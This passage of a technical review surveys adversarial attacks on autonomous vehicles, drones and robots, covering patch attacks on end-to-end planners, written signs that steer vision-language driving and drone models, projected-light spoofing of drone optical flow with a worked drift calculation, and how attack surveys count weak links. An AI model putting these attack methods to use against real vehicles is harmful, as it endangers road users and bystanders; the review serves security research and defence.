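| GTRS-DP | 0.78 → 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 → 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 → 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives a maximum collision rate of 60.4%, but its results list that figure as the rate of leaving the drivable area. The highest collision rate is 50.7%.

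For comparison, the researchers tried to change the network's visual features as much as possible, without aiming for a particular path. This left DiffusionDrive's score almost unchanged, at 0.92. An attacker therefore has to shift the features in a direction that changes the selected path.

GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each candidate for safety, including the risk of collision. But these scores come from the same disturbed features, so the attack can corrupt them as well. None of the four planners has an explicit safety filter between the scoring and the vehicle's motion, and Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues recommend adding one. Such a filter would need information the attack hasn't corrupted, or it could approve the same unsafe path.

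The attack was much weaker when the researchers used the same simulated patch on other vehicles in every scene. Collisions rose from 1.3% to 13.6% for DiffusionDrive, but only from 9.3% to 10.7% for GTRS-DP. The stronger version took one to two seconds to calculate each disturbance on an ordinary graphics card, which is too slow to respond to a live camera image. NAVSIM is also not a closed-loop test.

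### Text and posters that change the decision

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and can describe a scene or recommend an action in words. In some designs, a conventional controller then carries out the recommendation. Turning the written recommendation into motion is an extra step that a network mapping camera images directly to steering doesn't have.

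*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) tested three vision-language driving models in simulation. A patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and one on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5–76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8–6.3% without a patch, though these figures don't measure collisions. The wrong recommendations lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, half a second apart, so a filter for brief errors might not stop them.

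An attacker can also write an instruction on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model that correctly stopped for pedestrians even though someone was holding up a sign with the word "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours, the model decided to drive on. Their method searches for wording and appearance that work across many images of a scene. It succeeded in up to 81.8% of tests on the driving model DriveLM and in at least 87% with a real robotic vehicle. The attacker knows the model's task and standing instructions but can't see its internals.

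A defence can't safely ignore all text, because drivers have to obey road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports that an advertisement in an edited street scene made an unprotected model turn right, and that the model also chose to drive forward despite a "Road Closed" sign. The paper proposes a defence that judges whether the text is relevant and compares it with what else is visible.

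### Drones and small robots

A drone can react to a false measurement without detecting any object. Many small drones hold their position with a camera that faces the ground. The software measures optical flow, the apparent motion of the image. If the image moves at *p* pixels per second, the camera is at height *h* and its focal length is *f* pixels, the drone's estimated speed over the ground is

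*v* = *ph*/*f*.

A moving pattern of projected light can create false flow. Suppose a drone hovers 2 metres above a plain floor, with *f* = 400, and a projected pattern moves to the right at 0.5 metres per second. The image moves at 100 pixels per second, so the software calculates that the drone is drifting left. The controller flies the drone right until the pattern appears still. The drone is then following the pattern, and after ten seconds it has moved about 5 metres.

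This simple calculation assumes that the pattern dominates the image and no other sensor corrects the estimate. If the software gave equal weight to an accurate speed from a satellite receiver, the drift would halve to 0.25 metres per second, and the satellite positions would also show that the drone had moved. The pattern also takes up less of the image as the drone climbs. A pattern 2 metres wide spans 400 pixels at a height of 2 metres but only 80 at 10 metres. The attack is therefore most plausible indoors and close to the ground. On a ground robot, the wheel sensors would contradict the false motion.

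A printed patch on the ground soon leaves a moving drone's view. If the camera sees 10 metres of ground along the flight path and the drone flies at 5 metres per second, the patch is visible for about two seconds. An attacker could instead use a second drone to keep the patch in front of the victim's camera as the victim moves. Hanfeld and colleagues described this approach in 2023 as flying adversarial patches. But the second drone has to stay in view, where a collision-avoidance system might detect it.

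More recent tests target drones that use vision-language models. Signs designed by Burbano and colleagues succeeded in up to 72.8% of simulated emergency landings, where a message on a rooftop could influence the choice of landing site. Against a system that identifies a target from a description in words, the success rate reached 95.5%. The attacker doesn't need to falsify the drone's position or speed, because a flight controller that works correctly can still take the drone to the wrong place.

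Robots that handle objects or follow spoken instructions may use vision-language-action models, which convert images and instructions into movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch meant to push such a robot towards the attacker's chosen action whenever the patch is in view. In one version, the attacker only needs to submit images and instructions to the model and observe the actions it returns.

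### Do fewer stages let more errors through?

The number of stages is a poor guide to how easily an error spreads, because one link that stops many errors can be as effective as several that each stop only a few. As calculated earlier, four links that each pass on 90% of errors let through about 66% in total, slightly more than a single link that passes on 62%. The 62% is the share of edited predictions that changed the plan in the probing study. Those edits were not attacks, so the comparison is only an illustration.

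Attacks on end-to-end systems seem to take a different path, but not clearly an easier one. Attackers don't have to delete a track or defeat an overlap check, but they do have to shift the learned features in a direction that affects the plan. This is much easier with full knowledge of the network, as in the DERAIL tests, though crude disturbances such as continuous blur can also work without it. None of these studies ran the same attacks on both kinds of system in the same closed-loop scenes, which would be necessary to find out whether end-to-end systems are more vulnerable overall.

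The argument that errors spread more easily is stronger for small drones, but mainly because they lack redundant sensors. A second, independent measurement of the drone's own speed could correct a false estimate of it, while tracking and predicting other vehicles would not.

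## Which links do the surveys find weakest?

Researchers attack perception more than any other part of the vehicle, but that doesn't make perception the weakest part. A link can be weak in four different senses:

- **Most often attacked:** more papers attack this link than any other.
- **Easiest to reach:** an outsider can disturb it with little equipment, access or inside knowledge.
- **Least filtered afterwards:** few later stages can stop an error that starts here.
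- **Least examined:** few researchers have tested it, so its resistance to attack is largely unknown.

An attacker can easily reach a camera detector, but the tracker may filter out the detector's errors. The table shows what was counted in each survey and which conclusion the count supports.

| Survey | What they counted | Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Attacks and defences, by target | Over 86% on perception, none on prediction or planning | Up to 2021, perception was most often attacked, and prediction and planning were least examined |
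| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Papers reporting a vehicle failure, by attacked module | 13 on perception, 7 on end-to-end systems, 1 on prediction and planning, 0 on localisation or control | Perception is most often attacked |
| Khan and colleagues | Perception attacks, by the stage where the attacker interferes | 41 at sensor input, 7 at processing, 6 at fusion | Sensor input is most often attacked, and fusion is little examined |
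| Zhang and colleagues | Attacks on object detection or localisation, by whether the tests included fusion | 4 of 59 | Fusion is little examined |
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | Examples of attacks, by layer | 9 on perception, 7 on planning, 7 on control | Every layer has known vulnerabilities |

Khan and colleagues let a paper count at more than one stage, so their three figures add up to more than their 48 papers.

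In Shen and colleagues' data, cameras account for 60.0% of the work and LiDAR for 21.5%. These must be shares of all the work, not just the work on perception as the paper says, because its tables contain only three entries for radar and fused perception. Localisation, end-to-end driving and the chassis each account for 6.2% or less.

They attribute the imbalance to access. An attacker at the roadside can disturb a camera or LiDAR directly, but can feed the predictor false data only by manipulating the detector's output. They also argue that prediction and planning are at least as important as perception, because errors in those stages affect driving decisions more directly. The paper counts don't show which links are easiest to reach or which let errors through with the least filtering.

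The gap in research on later stages has since narrowed. Zhang and colleagues list five papers that attack prediction and one that attacks planning, all from 2022 or later.

### Do more papers mean a weaker part?

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed attack object detection and tracking, and they take this as a sign that detection and tracking is the most vulnerable part of an autonomous vehicle.

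The count can't show which component is most vulnerable, because it includes only papers that reported a vehicle failure. Comparing vulnerability would also require the number of attacks that failed. Suppose researchers try 100 attacks on detectors, of which 10% affect the vehicle, and five attacks on planners, of which 60% do. If each success leads to a paper, the count will include ten papers on detectors and three on planners, although each attack on a planner was six times as likely to succeed.

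How often researchers attack a link depends partly on how convenient it is to study. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that researchers attacking a vehicle's camera software can reuse the many existing attacks on image networks. Shen and colleagues found that half of the attacks they reviewed change an object's surface texture, and they think this method is popular because it directly adapts earlier attacks on stored images.

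Differences in code release may add to the imbalance. Shen and colleagues found that more than half of the papers from computer vision and machine-learning conferences had released their code, compared with 7 of 34 from security conferences. Only one of the 12 security papers on sensor attacks had released its code. It is therefore much easier for a newcomer to start from an existing image attack than from a laser experiment.

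Khan and colleagues say that researchers rely heavily on recorded datasets such as KITTI. Studying coordinated attacks on several sensors requires expensive equipment or advanced simulators, and commercial manufacturers rarely let academics see how their vehicles combine sensor data. The work also requires expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering, and few research groups have all three.

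The zero for localisation needs similar caution. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that it arises because localisation is hard to simulate faithfully. Their inclusion rules probably matter too, because they accepted only attacks on deep-learning models, and many vehicles estimate their position with a Kalman filter. Their collection omits, for example, the satellite spoofing attack that sent a simulated Apollo vehicle into a road barrier. The same rule would also exclude much of the research on attacks against conventional controllers.

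The 13 perception papers show that errors in perception can lead to vehicle failures, but not how often this happens or whether errors elsewhere would lead to failures more easily. The same limits apply to end-to-end systems, which the researchers call highly vulnerable because these systems act directly on raw sensor data.

### One attack, several categories

The counts also depend on how researchers classify an attack. Shen and colleagues list the dirty-road attack on OpenPilot's lane centring under camera perception, because it misleads a lane detector. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list it under end-to-end systems. Moving this paper to perception would raise their perception total from 13 to 14 and lower their end-to-end total from 7 to 6.

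Lopez Pellicer and colleagues differ more widely because they classify attacks by the attacker's aim. They assign to the perception layer only attacks that add something to the vehicle's picture of its surroundings or remove something from it. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign still detects a sign and can still follow the road, but it makes the wrong decision. They therefore place attacks on traffic signs under planning, while the other surveys treat them as attacks on perception.

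They also assign the drone that carries an adversarial patch to the control layer, whereas Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues assign it to perception. This helps explain why their examples are spread so evenly over the three layers. They don't name a weakest layer, and they chose the examples to illustrate each one, so the number of examples in a layer doesn't measure how much research exists.

### Two opposite counts of sensor fusion

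The surveys' figures appear to conflict most on fusion, the combining of data from different types of sensor. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected 21 papers, of which 10 study attacks on vehicles that use fusion and 11 study attacks on vehicles that use only one type of sensor. Zhang and colleagues find that researchers tested only 4 of 59 attacks, or about 7%, under fusion.

These figures are compatible because they count different things. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify each attack by the whole driving system. They count the 2019 laser attack that created phantom objects in Apollo as an attack on a fused system, because Apollo uses several types of sensor. But that attack targeted the LiDAR detector, and in the graph by Zhang and colleagues, it reaches the brakes only if LiDAR dominates sensor fusion. They also count patches on stop signs as attacks on a fused system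 when the car runs Apollo, even though a LiDAR detector would not normally provide a check on the camera's reading of a sign.

The inclusion rules widen the gap between the figures. The smaller collection includes only papers that report a vehicle failure, which favours tests on complete systems such as Apollo that often have several types of sensor. Zhang and colleagues also include attacks tested on a single detector, with no fusion to overcome.

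Of the 48 papers Khan and colleagues survey, 17 concern cameras, 17 LiDAR, seven radar and seven fused systems. In three of the seven papers on fused systems, the attacks disturb only one type of sensor, and in the other four they disturb at least two. Sixteen of the 48 papers propose fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe.

Fusion is among the least examined links, but these counts don't show that it is easy to defeat. In experiments by Hallyburton and colleagues, most fusion networks blocked a simple LiDAR phantom on an empty road. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that almost every attack on a fused system in their collection required white-box knowledge of the network.

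### Cameras and LiDAR as entry points

The surveys contain better evidence about which sensors are easiest to reach.

| | Camera (2D) | LiDAR (3D) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly patterns, altered signs or projected light in the surroundings | Either physical objects in the surroundings or laser signals aimed at the sensor |
| Knowledge | Usually the target network, though some attacks need none | The network for specially designed shapes, the sensor's properties for many laser attacks |
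| Physical tests | Commercial cars and research vehicles | Research vehicles and sensors mounted on cars |

Khan and colleagues conclude that camera attacks mostly change the surroundings, while LiDAR and radar attacks interfere with the sensor's signals. They consider changes to the surroundings more accessible to attackers, which is plausible because a printed sign needs no aiming and can stay in place after the attacker leaves.

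In the surveys' tables, eight of the 17 LiDAR papers describe attacks that use physical objects instead of signals. An attacker may be able to disturb a LiDAR without a laser by placing a sheet of cardboard beside the road. How much access an attacker needs therefore depends more on whether the attack uses an object or a signal than on whether it targets a camera or a LiDAR.

Khan and colleagues also claim that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras. The text of the survey by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues seems to support this, since the four papers described there as black-box at the network level all concern cameras. In one of them, marks on the road led a Tesla to follow a false lane line towards oncoming traffic.

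But their detailed table also records black-box variants in two LiDAR papers, one on falsified shared data and the other on a 3D-printed object beside the road. Shen and colleagues list a LiDAR spoofing attack from 2020 that required no knowledge of the network. Zhang and colleagues describe black-box attacks on radar, in which the attacker observes the radar's signals and estimates their pattern. The claim by Khan and colleagues may be true of their 48 papers, but it is too strong as a general rule.

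The term "black-box" also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of knowledge an attacker may need. Designing a patch usually requires access to the target network or a similar one, but not to the camera's electronics. Many laser attacks need no access to the network, but they do require details of the LiDAR's timing. The removal attack on the small Autoware vehicle didn't involve a detection network.

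A black-box attack may also be possible but unreliable. Black-box patches meant to hide signs from production cars failed in 28 of 30 test cases.

Physical tests of camera attacks have gone further than those of LiDAR attacks. The only commercial cars in the attacks collected by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues are two Tesla models and a Renault with a Mobileye driver-assistance system, and all were attacked through their cameras. The LiDAR attacks in that collection used the Apollo driving software. Later experiments tested lasers against a moving car, but a person was driving it at the higher speeds. Khan and colleagues say simulation can't fully replace such tests, because common simulators don't model the timing of LiDAR pulses or how a laser beam spreads. Only 15 of the 48 papers they survey include real-world tests.

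LiDAR phantoms are hardest to create at close range, as explained earlier. Zhang and colleagues find that lasers and other strong light aimed at cameras are also less effective at close range, because a nearby object fills more of the image and the attack has more visual detail to disturb. Printed patches can behave differently. ShapeShifter, for example, worked best close to the sign.

Cameras are probably easier than LiDAR to attack without special equipment. Ease of attack is a poor measure of danger, though, because later stages may still filter out the error.

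### Which errors meet the fewest filters?

Only Zhang and colleagues systematically examine what happens to errors after they enter the system. Their graphs show how much an error's path varies between attacks. In the graph for false lane lines, the error passes from the patch to lane detection and then to planning, and the vehicle leaves the road. The only stated requirement is that the error persist reliably from frame to frame. An attack that hijacks a track has to pass through detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and it requires high precision and a vehicle that detects objects with cameras alone.

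For this reason, false lane lines may well be the least filtered error in a car that steers by camera. The OpenPilot experiments described earlier also suggest this.

The conclusion doesn't apply to every vehicle. A car that steers by its position on a map doesn't need the painted lines to stay in its lane. A localisation error can be dangerous in such a car because it has a similarly direct route to the steering. It can also be hard to cause, because an attacker must first get it through the filter that combines the position sources.

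A path with no written condition in the graphs may still be blocked in practice. The experts who drew the graphs may have had no evidence about a safeguard, or the original paper may have tested a system without one.

### What would a direct comparison require?

The chance that an attack through link *i* changes how the vehicle drives can be written as

P<sub>*i*</sub> = *a<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>*,

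where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the attacker can create the error at that link, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the error then survives to affect the vehicle. A link that is easy to reach has a high *a<sub>i</sub>*, and one whose errors later stages rarely filter has a high *s<sub>i</sub>*.

The stage that is easier to attack can be the one whose errors less often affect the vehicle. For example, if an attacker can cause a detection error 80% of the time and 10% of those errors affect the vehicle, the attack has an 8% chance of affecting it. If the attacker can cause a planning error only 5% of the time but 90% of those errors affect the vehicle, the chance is 4.5%. In this example, the detector is the greater risk even though later stages filter out most of its errors.

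Researchers know much more about how attacks affect individual components than about how they affect the whole vehicle or robot. Shen and colleagues found that 90.5% of the work they reviewed measured errors in the attacked component, while only about a quarter measured the effect on the complete system.

To estimate *s<sub>i</sub>*, researchers could insert errors at each link of the same driving system and measure how the vehicle behaves in a closed loop. Shen and colleagues stress that such results are comparable only if they come from the same scenarios and are calculated the same way. For example, braking distances differ greatly between a highway and a local road.

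Choosing equivalent errors would be difficult, because a half-metre error in a detected box may be much easier or harder to cause than a half-metre error in a forecast. Estimating *a<sub>i</sub>* would therefore require a separate set of attacks under the same limits on equipment, access and knowledge.

Researchers must also separate a weakness in a later stage from errors that it merely receives. Shen and colleagues suggest several ways to do this:

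- **Drive another vehicle near the target.** Perception can then work correctly while the predictor receives unusual but real movements. The vehicle must move at a plausible speed and without gaps in its path.
- **Falsify the target's position.** This isolates the planner only if the vehicle relies on the falsified source alone. Otherwise, the result also depends on the localisation filter.
- **Send false messages inside the software.** This gives researchers direct control over the input to prediction or planning, but it assumes an attacker who has already compromised the vehicle.

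None of the five surveys reports a comparison of all the links in the chain. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include a 2020 attack by Jha and colleagues that altered the outputs of detection, tracking and fusion in a simulated Apollo vehicle, but they record only one combined outcome for it. The closed-loop lane-keeping study described earlier compared two links and found the steering network more sensitive than lane detection. It didn't include object tracking, prediction of other vehicles or sensor fusion, so its results don't show how those links compare.
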